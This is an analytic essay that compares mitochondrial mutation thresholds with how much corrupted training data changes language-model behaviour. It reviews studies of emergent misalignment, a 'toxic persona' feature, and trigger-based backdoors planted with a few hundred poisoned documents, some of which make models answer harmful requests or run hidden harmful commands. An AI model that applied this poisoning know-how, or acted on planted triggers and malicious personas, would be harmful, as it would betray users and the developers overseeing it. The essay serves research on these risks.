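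Even a low share of this mutation can cause disease, but it may be diabetes rather than MELAS, the disease that appears above the classical threshold. The diabetes typically starts at 35 to 40, whereas MELAS most often starts in childhood. A carrier at 25 per cent would test negative for muscle disease but might test positive for diabetes. Similarly, a model trained on corrupted data may seem unaffected only because the evaluation covers the wrong behaviour.

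The effect of a low share of mutant copies on the cell is less clear. McMillan and colleagues' cybrids with 33 per cent mutant copies respired about twice as fast as normal cells at a normal blood-sugar level, while Picard and colleagues found modest defects at similar shares. The mutation may also do more than reduce the energy supply. According to *The Mitochondrial m.3243A>G Mutation on the Dish, Lessons from In Vitro Models*, many of the changes in energy-related genes do not occur in cells without mtDNA. It is mostly unknown whether these changes protect or harm the cell.

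### A single switch instead of several

Aryaman and colleagues reanalysed six of Picard and colleagues' measurements and argued that a single critical share, *h*\*, could explain the pattern up to 90 per cent. The total number of mtDNA copies, *N*, hardly varied between the cell lines, so they treated it as constant. The number of normal copies is then

*N*⁺ = *N*(1 − *h*).

They also assumed that a cell's energy need is proportional to its volume, *V*, and that supply matches need:

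*V* = *k*ₒ*P*⁺ + *k*₉*M*.

Here *P*⁺ is the amount of respiratory-chain protein, *M* is the amount of RNA for glycolysis enzymes, and *k*ₒ and *k*₉ are constants that convert each into a supply of energy.

In the model, *P*⁺ depends on the number of normal copies multiplied by the amount of RNA made from them, which also depends on the number of normal copies. If RNA breaks down at a fixed rate, protein falls in proportion to (1 − *h*)², so about half of it is gone when the mutant share *h* is 30 per cent. *M* stays constant at first, so the energy supply falls and the cell shrinks, which keeps the density of normal copies steady.

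At *h*\* the cell is close to its minimum size. Beyond this point it makes more glycolysis RNA and breaks down its respiratory-chain RNA more slowly, so it recovers some volume. By about 50 per cent heteroplasmy, the cell cannot slow this breakdown any further, and respiratory capacity declines again. The critical share therefore marks a change in how the cell copes rather than a collapse in its function. In the model, maximum respiratory capacity is proportional to *P*⁺ and has no separate threshold.

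The location of the switch is very uncertain. The middle half of the model's estimates lies between 34 and 44 per cent heteroplasmy, but the 5th and 95th percentiles are 27 and 89 per cent. The model has 12 adjustable parameters, and Aryaman and colleagues chose its structure after seeing the data. The model also fails at 100 per cent heteroplasmy. Between 90 and 100 per cent heteroplasmy, glycolysis RNA fell by 57 per cent while the cells kept their volume and growth rate, and it is unclear where they got their energy.

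Aryaman and colleagues also warn that the original experiment had only one biological replicate. Picard and colleagues measured RNA from each cell line several times, which tests the precision of the measurements but not whether a second set of cybrids would fall into the same groups. Cybrids of this kind often gain or lose chromosomes, so a jump between two lines could come from a chromosome change in one of them. But the expression of some genes changed steadily with the mutant share, which random chromosome changes would not produce.

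Kidere and colleagues found that the activity of 1,247 nuclear genes differed between m.13513G>A cybrid lines with 50 and 70 per cent mutant copies, a large change over a small range. But when they grew fresh cells and rechecked ten genes that had stood out in the RNA data, only four followed the original trend. The finding of four states in the m.3243A>G cybrids is plausible, but someone needs to repeat it.

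### The share or the number of normal copies

If a cell needs a minimum number of normal copies, *n*, the threshold expressed as a share is

*h* = 1 − *n*/*N*.

In the simple spare-capacity formula, *s* becomes *N*/*n*, where *N* is the total number of mtDNA copies in the cell and *n* is the number of normal copies it needs. A cell that needs 400 normal copies has a threshold of 60 per cent if it holds 1,000 copies in all, and 90 per cent if it holds 4,000. A cell could therefore escape a defect by multiplying all its mtDNA, including the mutant copies, even if the mutant share stayed the same.

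In patients with either of two mtDNA mutations, segments of muscle fibre seem to keep normal oxidase activity as long as they keep a minimum amount of normal mtDNA. Burr and Chinnery also cite evidence that a higher total copy number can delay mtDNA disease or make it milder in humans and mice.

The number of normal copies may also explain why the two sets of m.3243A>G cybrids gave different results. McMillan and colleagues' cells with 33 per cent mutant copies had 2.2 to 3.7 times as much mtDNA as normal cells. Two-thirds of it was normal, so they had about 1.5 to 2.5 times the usual number of normal copies, and they respired more. Picard and colleagues' cells with 20 to 30 per cent mutant copies had roughly the usual amount of mtDNA, so they had fewer normal copies than a healthy cell. But McMillan and colleagues' cells also had about three times the normal mass of mitochondria, which could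 have raised respiration by itself.

In muscle from patients with m.3243A>G, many fibre sections contain plenty of normal mtDNA but have almost no oxidase activity, so the mutant copies apparently interfere with the normal ones or their products. According to *The molecular pathology of pathogenic mitochondrial tRNA variants*, this may happen because the altered transfer RNA leads cells to build the wrong amino acids into proteins. Yet Aryaman and colleagues cite an experiment in which this mutation behaved as recessive. Researchers fused cells that had only m.3243A>G copies with cells that had only copies with a different transfer RNA mutation. Each type could supply what the other lacked, and respiration recovered within ten days.

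Evidence from patients has not settled whether the severity of disease depends on the share of mutant copies or the number of normal ones. *Wild-Type Mitochondrial DNA Copy Number in Urinary Cells as a Useful Marker* proposes using the number of normal copies in urine cells to gauge the severity of m.3243A>G disease. *Constitutive activation of the PI3K-Akt-mTORC1 pathway sustains the m.3243 A > G mtDNA mutation* reports that drugs that inhibit a growth-signalling pathway lowered the mutant share in patients' cells and partly restored their energy production. This result supports the view that the mutant share matters, but such drugs also change metabolism directly.

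Souly and colleagues found that poisoning a language model takes a constant number of corrupted documents. Neither side of this dispute proposes a matching rule for mitochondria. Biologists who doubt that the share of mutant copies sets the threshold count normal copies instead. If a minimum number of normal copies were all that mattered, adding mutant copies to a fixed number of normal ones would do no harm.

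### Mutations that act at a low share

Some mutations are functionally dominant, meaning that they do harm even when normal copies greatly outnumber mutant ones. The clearest case is m.5545C>T, which changes the middle of the three letters that the transfer RNA for tryptophan uses to read the genetic code. Affected tissues had less than 25 per cent mutant copies, and the threshold in cybrids was between 4 and 8 per cent.

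The altered transfer RNA may read the wrong codons and put tryptophan where another amino acid belongs. Additional normal copies would not repair a protein that already contains the error. Suppose a protein has 20 positions where this can happen, with a 5 per cent chance of an error at each. Only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of the protein molecules would then be free of errors.

Strongly dominant mutations, which cause harm when only a few per cent of mtDNA copies carry them, are probably rare, although doctors can easily overlook a mutation at such a low level. *Regulation of nuclear epigenome by mitochondrial DNA heteroplasmy* reports that one adult in eight has a disease-associated mutation in at least 1 per cent of mtDNA copies, but only about one person in 5,000 has an mtDNA disease. If many of these mutations were harmful at a few per cent, far more people would be ill.

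Dominant mutations have thresholds closer to the machine-learning results, but a threshold of 4 per cent is still 25,000 times the corrupted share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

### Four predictions for corrupted data

Taken at face value, the ordinary recessive case gives four predictions for a model trained on a mixture of clean and corrupted examples.

1. There is a silent range. Up to some corrupted share, the model behaves like one trained only on clean data. The diabetes at low shares of m.3243A>G suggests that this range may hold for one behaviour and not for another, so an experiment has to name the behaviour it measures.

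2. Harm rises steeply after the silent range. Going from 0 to 50 per cent corrupted data might do less damage than going from 70 to 80 per cent. To test this, researchers need several corrupted shares on each side of the bend, and not just two or three in all, as in many of the cell experiments.

3. The critical share is high, in the tens of per cent, where clean data does the same job as the corrupted data should have done. Wrong answers to arithmetic questions would be an example, if the training set also contains many correct answers to similar questions. The prediction does not extend to a trigger phrase that appears in no clean example.

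4. Every addition of clean data protects the model, or at worst does nothing. With the number of corrupted examples fixed, more clean data lowers the corrupted share and raises the number of good examples, so both accounts of the cellular threshold agree. The muscle fibres that fail despite plentiful normal mtDNA show that the protection can be weak. But if extra clean examples made a model's behaviour worse, neither account could explain it.

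## How much bad fine-tuning data it takes to change general behaviour

Fine-tuning on a mixture of good and bad answers is the closest match in machine learning to heteroplasmy, because the clean and corrupted examples teach opposite answers to the same kind of question. Researchers have mostly run these experiments to study emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the examples were bad health advice, or 75 per cent were insecure code. But the percentage at which it appears depends heavily on which questions researchers ask the model and what kind of clean data they mix in.

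### Good and bad answers in one training set

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on various mixtures of good and bad answers, always with 6,000 examples in total. For health and several other fields, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. For code, they used 6,000 programming requests with secure and insecure solutions.

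Each model answered 44 questions meant to measure broad misbehaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers and counted those that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models fine-tuned on subtly wrong health advice gave such answers when 25 per cent of the data was bad (1,500 bad examples and 4,500 good ones). With insecure code it took 75 per cent, and the effect was mild. At 5 per cent the count was zero for both.

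These results locate the onset only roughly. It lies between 5 and 25 per cent bad data for health advice, and 75 per cent is only an upper limit for code. Wang and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds on each all-good and all-bad data set, but they report no repeat runs for the mixtures, so one unusual run could have shifted either estimate.

Part of the gap between health and code may come from the test. Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so the models trained on health advice faced some questions close to their training data. Insecure code also causes less misalignment than bad advice even when all the data is bad, and a weaker effect becomes visible only at a higher share of bad data. Suppose the rate of bad answers rises with the cube of that share, and researchers notice the effect when the rate reaches 1 per cent. If the rate is 60 per cent when all the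 data is bad, they will notice the effect at a share of 26 per cent. If it is only 10 per cent, they will notice it at 46 per cent, although the two curves have the same shape.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o and gave more detail about the spacing between the proportions of wrong answers and the number of repeat runs. They used 6,000 examples, five proportions of wrong answers and three seeds for each mixture. They tested each model on about 100 questions from the field it was fine-tuned on and on general questions like those of Wang and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of dangerous or harmful answers from models trained on obviously wrong advice.

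| Wrong answers in training data | Finance model, finance questions | Finance model, general questions | Legal model, legal questions | Legal model, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 75% | 51 | 9.5 | 37 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 72 | 22.5 | 87 | 29.7 |

All four curves are flat at first and then steep, like the curve for a cell with mutant mitochondrial DNA. Harmful answers appear at a lower share of bad data within the field of the fine-tuning data than in general conversation. Subtly wrong legal advice caused the sharpest rise in harmful answers to general questions, from zero when 75 per cent of the data was bad to 46.5 per cent when 90 per cent was bad. Models trained on insecure code gave no harmful answers to general questions at any share of bad data.

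The simple spare-capacity formula fits the first column fairly well. With *s* = 1.8, the threshold is 44 per cent, and the predicted losses at the three highest shares are 10, 55 and 82 per cent, against measured rates of 10, 51 and 72 per cent. However, many other S-shaped curves would fit five points equally well. The formula fails for general questions, because it predicts a complete loss of function when all the data is bad, but models trained only on bad advice often still answer most general questions acceptably.

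Ouyang and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion than their data supports. They warn that 10 to 25 per cent wrong data dramatically degrades a model, yet at those shares at most one answer in 100 was dangerous in finance, health or law. The number of excellent answers did fall, in finance from 89 to 16 in 100 with only 10 per cent wrong data, but the comparison was with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. Without a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, we cannot tell whether the drop came from the wrong examples or from the correct ones, which may have been good but not excellent.

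The tests were also run at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. A model that would otherwise give a harmful answer one time in five could score zero at this setting, so a gradual change might look like a threshold.

### False facts

The experiment with the most closely matched clean and corrupted examples tested facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 topics. Some texts gave the correct answer to a question, such as Paris for the capital of France, and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. The researchers varied the share of false texts and then asked the models the questions.

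When 10 per cent of the training texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the texts were false, and to more than 55 per cent when 90 or 100 per cent were. Typically, another 25 to 35 per cent of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Excluding those, very roughly 10 per cent of answers were false when 10 per cent of the texts were, 40 per cent when 50 per cent were, and 80 per cent when 90 per cent were.

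On average, the models repeated a falsehood about as often as it appeared in their training texts. The results show no obvious silent range, although the models may have made a few of the errors at the 10 per cent level even without false texts. This is a problem for the mitochondrial comparison, because clean data should compensate best when a true and a false answer compete on the same question. The result looks more like the COX1 mutation m.6930G>A, which also had no silent range.

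One explanation is that a model trained to predict text learns how often each answer occurs. Another is that each fact has a threshold at a different share of false texts, so the average rises gradually, as it does in a muscle whose fibres each fail sharply. Churina and colleagues found that some facts shifted much more than others under the same training, and common, concrete facts shifted most. They also measured the true answer's lead over the false one inside the models. In the late layers, the average lead was between 3 and 4 with 10 per cent false texts, which makes the true answer at least 20 times as likely as the false one. The lead fell to about −1.5 at 50 per cent, −4.5 at 90 per cent and −7.3 at 100 per cent, and it varied widely between questions. Choosing between the explanations would require tracking individual facts at many more than four shares of false texts.

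### Clean data protects the questions it resembles

In practice, the clean part of a training set is often unrelated to the corrupted part. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-4.1, on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They trained at least three models for each mixture and sampled 100 answers from each model to eight general questions.

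When up to 90 per cent of the fine-tuning data was insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. These results alone would suggest a very high threshold. But the team also asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a snippet of Python code, which made the prompts look more like the insecure examples.

| Insecure code in training data | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, code format |
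|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Even 5 per cent insecure code in the training data caused some misalignment in this format. For GPT-4o, nearly all the rise in misalignment came before the share of insecure code reached 20 per cent, and going from 20 to 90 per cent added less than 3 percentage points. Mitochondrial mutations show the reverse pattern, with little effect until the mutant share is high and a steep rise after that.

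Clean data seems to protect against misalignment mainly on questions that resemble it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the clean examples were secure code, and 75 per cent insecure code caused mild misalignment on general questions. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the clean examples were conversations much like the test questions, and GPT-4o tolerated 90 per cent bad data. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and graders, but it fits the results in the code format, where ordinary conversations offered little protection.

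Through complementation, normal mtDNA can compensate for mutant mtDNA only in the parts of a cell that its products reach. Similarly, clean conversations in the training data apparently do not correct the model's behaviour on prompts that look like code. The code format acts much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it deliberately.

Clean examples can fail to protect a model even when they have the same form as the corrupted ones. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes where every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 10 to 30 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But at 20 per cent, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. The training data contained no safe fish recipes,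 which could have taught the model not to associate fish with harm.

Averages can also hide differences between questions. As the share of insecure code rose, misalignment appeared abruptly on some questions, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the team trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. The mitochondrial model cannot explain such a peak, because in it more mutant copies never improve function.

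### An internal change that comes first

Wang and colleagues also looked for changes inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million, with 64 active for each token. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm.

The feature with the strongest link to misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made such answers less common. The feature is therefore part of the cause of the misbehaviour, or at least a way to control it. They explain that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice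 strengthens the malicious ones because imitating them makes bad advice easier to predict.

This feature was clearly more active after fine-tuning on data containing only 5 per cent bad code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. As the share of bad code rose, the models next began to write more insecure code than models trained only on secure code, and then began to misbehave more broadly. Similarly, in mitochondrial disease an enzyme can lose activity long before a patient has symptoms, and the copper-deficient mice had muscle fibres that respired normally with little reserve left.

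But the feature may rise early because its activity is a more sensitive measure than the misalignment score, not because the model has a reserve that is running out. The activity is a continuous quantity averaged over many words, whereas the score counts only clearly malicious answers. A test like the azide experiment on the mice could help settle this. Researchers would strengthen the toxic persona feature in small steps in a model trained on 5 per cent bad data and in one trained only on good data. If the first model turned malicious after much less strengthening, it would have less reserve. Wang and colleagues report such steering for the original model and for the fully misaligned ones, but not for models trained on mixtures of good and bad data.

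There is some evidence that the toxic persona feature can reveal problems that the main 44-question test misses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests. The model scored zero on the 44 questions, but it was more deceptive than a control model in other evaluations, and the feature was more active.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. This supports the idea that such features drive misalignment. However, they did not test the early warning, because they compared only all-good and all-bad training sets.

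The warning might also be weaker in realistic training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning leaves a strong mark on a model's internal activity, even when the model reads unrelated text. Mixing in unrelated data removed most of that mark, though sometimes the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. If the toxic persona feature faded too, it could become hard to see even in a model that had learned some of the bad behaviour. The feature did rise clearly at 5 per cent bad data in Wang and colleagues' mixtures, which suggests it would stay visible, but their clean examples came from the same field as the bad ones.

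### The share and the number of bad examples

In all these mixtures of fixed size, the share and the number of bad examples rise together. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, separated the two by varying the number of bad examples without including any clean data. When they fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5 per cent of those examples, or 295, had about the same effect.

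Wang and colleagues' 5 per cent mixtures contained almost the same number of bad examples, 300, but also 5,700 good ones, and the models trained on them showed no misalignment. The models, data and graders differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that clean examples of the same kind counteract bad ones. If so, the share of bad examples matters here, whereas the count mattered in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

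OLMo showed little misalignment when trained on 1 per cent of the bad advice, or 59 examples. This does not establish a minimum number of bad examples, because the training was so short. The team trained on 16 examples per step, so 59 examples allowed only about four steps, and the learning rate was still rising from its low starting value. When they repeated the examples to keep the amount of training constant, 1 per cent of the data produced either most of the full effect or hardly any, depending on which examples they used.

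The examples therefore differ greatly in how much they contribute to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues estimated each one's contribution, then removed some and retrained the model with 12 combinations of starting values and data order. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed little. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45 to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. All mutated copies count equally towards the mutant share *h*, but two training sets with the same corrupted share could have quite different effects.

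### Undoing the damage

A small amount of good training data can nearly eliminate emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on good examples. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5 per cent were.

By then, about 98 per cent of the model's fine-tuning examples had been bad, yet it behaved well. A cell with 98 per cent mutant mtDNA would usually be severely impaired. The mutant share describes what a cell contains now, but the corrupted share counts every example the model has been fine-tuned on, and recent examples can outweigh a much larger number of earlier ones. The corrupted share alone predicts behaviour only if the good and bad examples are well mixed.

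The recovery was also incomplete after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained above its original level. Dubiński and colleagues used much more data, retraining misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 good conversations. The models then seemed normal on general questions, but in the code format they still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

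Some of the speed may come from superficial differences between the good and bad answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

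This does not refute Wang and colleagues' result, which came from a different model and different data. But it means that studies of how clean data counteracts bad data should match the two for length and style. Otherwise the model may be responding more to the form of the clean answers than to their content. In an experiment that mixes clean and bad data, the same mismatch could shift the proportion of bad data at which behaviour starts to change.

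### How general the effect is

A threshold for emergent misalignment means little for a model that never becomes misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, as in earlier work. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds tested, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three other open models became misaligned with one of the two seeds.

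On average, the affected models had acquired 93 per cent of their eventual skill at writing insecure code before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of that skill. The onset of misalignment in a mixture experiment may therefore depend on training time as well as on the share of bad data.

However, insecure code seems to be an unusually weak cause of misalignment. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. All four became misaligned, at rates of 17 to 35 per cent, while good advice from the same fields had almost no effect. All the models Paulo and colleagues tested, some with only 1 billion parameters, also became misaligned after training on bad advice. The effect is probably common with bad advice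 but unreliable with bad code, so the 75 per cent onset for code is the less certain of Wang and colleagues' two figures.

Newer models vary widely in how much fine-tuning changes their behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. The scores had no clear relationship with model size.

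These scores are tentative because each combination of model and data set had only one training run. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusted only part of the model and left out a mechanism that most of its layers use to combine information across a text.

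The results here also depended on the choice of questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but it increased discrimination in the broader test.

Domingues and colleagues did not vary the share of bad data. The mixture experiments described here all used models from 2024 and 2025, and there appears to be no published dose-response curve for a model released in 2026. If a model resists even a training set that is entirely bad, as Qwen3.8-27B did, its curve has no onset. Gemma-4-31B had a low average score but scored 0.425 for deception, so for a model like that, the most useful curve to measure would be the one for deception.

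## Why a few hundred documents can plant a triggered behaviour

Changing a model's general behaviour usually takes a substantial share of bad examples, at least when the rest of the data contains good answers to similar questions. A backdoor can take far less. Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 documents in language models of every size they tested, while 100 documents failed. The threshold depends on the number of corrupted documents rather than their share of the training data, probably because clean text without the trigger never contradicts the planted rule.

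### The same 250 documents in small and large models

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that much text, which made eight set-ups. In each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran every combination with three random seeds.

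The team measured the gibberish backdoor by comparing the perplexity of a model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded writing. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The corrupted share cannot explain this pattern. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the shares below.

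| Poisoned documents | Training tokens | Corrupted share | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 billion | 0.0028% | No |
| 250 | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 250 | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

The failed attack in the first row had a corrupted share about 17 times that of the successful attack in the last row. A cell could not have a mutant share as low as 0.00016 per cent. In a cell with 10,000 copies of mtDNA, a single mutant copy is already 0.01 per cent of the total.

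The experiment shows only that the onset lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so we don't know how abrupt it is. We also don't know why the number needed stayed so constant across model sizes. The larger models had more clean text, which might weaken a backdoor, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and twice the usual text help to separate these effects, though only over a fourfold range.

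There is some evidence that larger models learn backdoors more easily. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. With one kind of trigger, the backdoor worked on 13 per cent of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore stay constant partly because larger models learn the backdoor faster, which offsets the greater dilution in their larger training sets. This makes little difference to developers, who usually increase model size and data together, but it matters more for the comparison with cells, because it would mean that clean text does compensate a little for poisoned text.

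### Density, order and earlier training

In an experiment that used less compute, Souly and colleagues varied the corrupted share more widely, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. At any given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate was similar across this fiftyfold range.

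Planting the backdoor took more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and dense batches use up many examples in few steps. But the number of steps is not the right measure on its own, because in another test four steps on entirely poisoned batches, about 4,100 examples in all, were enough. Whether one counts steps or examples hardly matters in a realistic attack, because poisoned documents are so rare that nearly every one falls in a step of its own.

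The amount of clean text a model had already processed made no visible difference to how quickly it learned the backdoor. The team gave the same fully poisoned batches to Pythia checkpoints taken 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into the original training, with the learning rate held constant. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

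For each poisoned example, the training data included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. However, all the additional clean data consisted of harmless requests, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a large surplus of refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

A second fine-tuning experiment comes closer to a fair test. The team trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger, and all the clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers. The backdoor reached an 80 per cent success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5 per cent of the smallest set and 0.05 per cent of the largest.

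To describe these results, the team fitted a formula for the success rate with *k* poisoned examples in a data set of size *n*:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*).

As *k* rises, this curve is flat at first, then steep, then levels off near 100 per cent. The formula contains *n*, but *n* has very little effect. For a success rate of 80 per cent, a data set 100 times larger requires only about 17 per cent more poisoned examples. The formula is a rough description, and with its constants rounded as above, it gives a required count of 32 to 37, which is too low. Many other formulas would fit almost as well.

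The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given way of training. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. In the Llama data, poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not. Putting them all at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed undid most of the attack.

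### How far the constant count extends

The models in the pretraining experiment were trained on much less text per parameter than most current models. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) pretrained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They included 25,600 poisoned examples for each of two triggers, which switched the language to French or German. The triggers worked about 90 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 99 per cent in the largest. This confirms that a backdoor can survive dilution in trillions of tokens, but 25,600 is about 100 times the number in question, and the team did not look for the smallest number that works.

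The most direct replication, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to take a hidden extra action when a trigger was present. The team varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49 per cent of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The team found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the share of poisoned examples instead.

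This supports the rule that the count matters, although the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. The threshold was also not sharp. Near it, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their backdoors worked between 23 and 99.7 per cent of the time. An average over such runs would not show how much the individual models differed, much as an average for a muscle does not show which fibres have failed.

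*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a much lower count. The backdoor was reliable from 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. In the smaller model, its success rate rose steeply with the share of poisoned data. It worked occasionally at 2.7 per cent, half the time at 3.5 per cent and almost always at 4.2 per cent. But these runs used a single data set, so either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data could explain the result.

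Some behaviours seem to take far more data. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model run a harmful command, and that would survive the further training on clean data that turned the model into an agent. With the harder of their two triggers, 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens made the finished agent produce the command on just 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. When the corrupted share was 0.1 per cent, which is 200 times as many documents, the figure rose to 20 per cent. These figures come from single runs, and the effect did not rise steadily at the lowest doses, since a larger share of 0.01 per cent gave only 0.8 per cent. Even so, 2,500 documents is ten times the well-known 250, and the effect was slight.

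The figure of 250 therefore has no general significance. The number of examples needed to plant a triggered behaviour ranges from about 15 to 1,000 or more, depending on the behaviour, the model and the training method. Adding clean data seems to hardly raise that number, at least for fairly simple triggered behaviours.

### A missing function and an added instruction

In the ordinary mitochondrial case, a function is missing and normal copies can supply it. A backdoor instead adds a rule for what to do when the trigger appears, and the model keeps everything it learned from clean text. Clean text could weaken this rule by showing the trigger followed by a normal response, but a rare trigger hardly ever appears there. The rule therefore causes almost no errors on clean examples, so training does little to remove it.

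A closer biological match might be a mutant copy of mitochondrial DNA that made a toxin in response to a chemical signal. Normal copies would not protect the cell unless they made an antidote. Even this comparison understates the effect a few corrupted documents can have, because one such copy among 10,000 would make very little toxin, whereas a model that has learned a rule can apply it at full strength.

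This contrast is an interpretation that Souly and colleagues did not set out to test, but several other results fit it. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, clean examples did not stop the model from learning the hidden action, but they did confine it to prompts with the trigger. Among successfully backdoored models, 31 of 36 took the action on at most 2 per cent of ordinary prompts when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The same data set thus had two thresholds, one in the number of corrupted examples needed to learn the behaviour and another near a corrupted share of 50 per cent for its spread to ordinary prompts. The second is much more like the threshold in a cell, and it applies to ordinary prompts, where clean examples do compete with poisoned ones.

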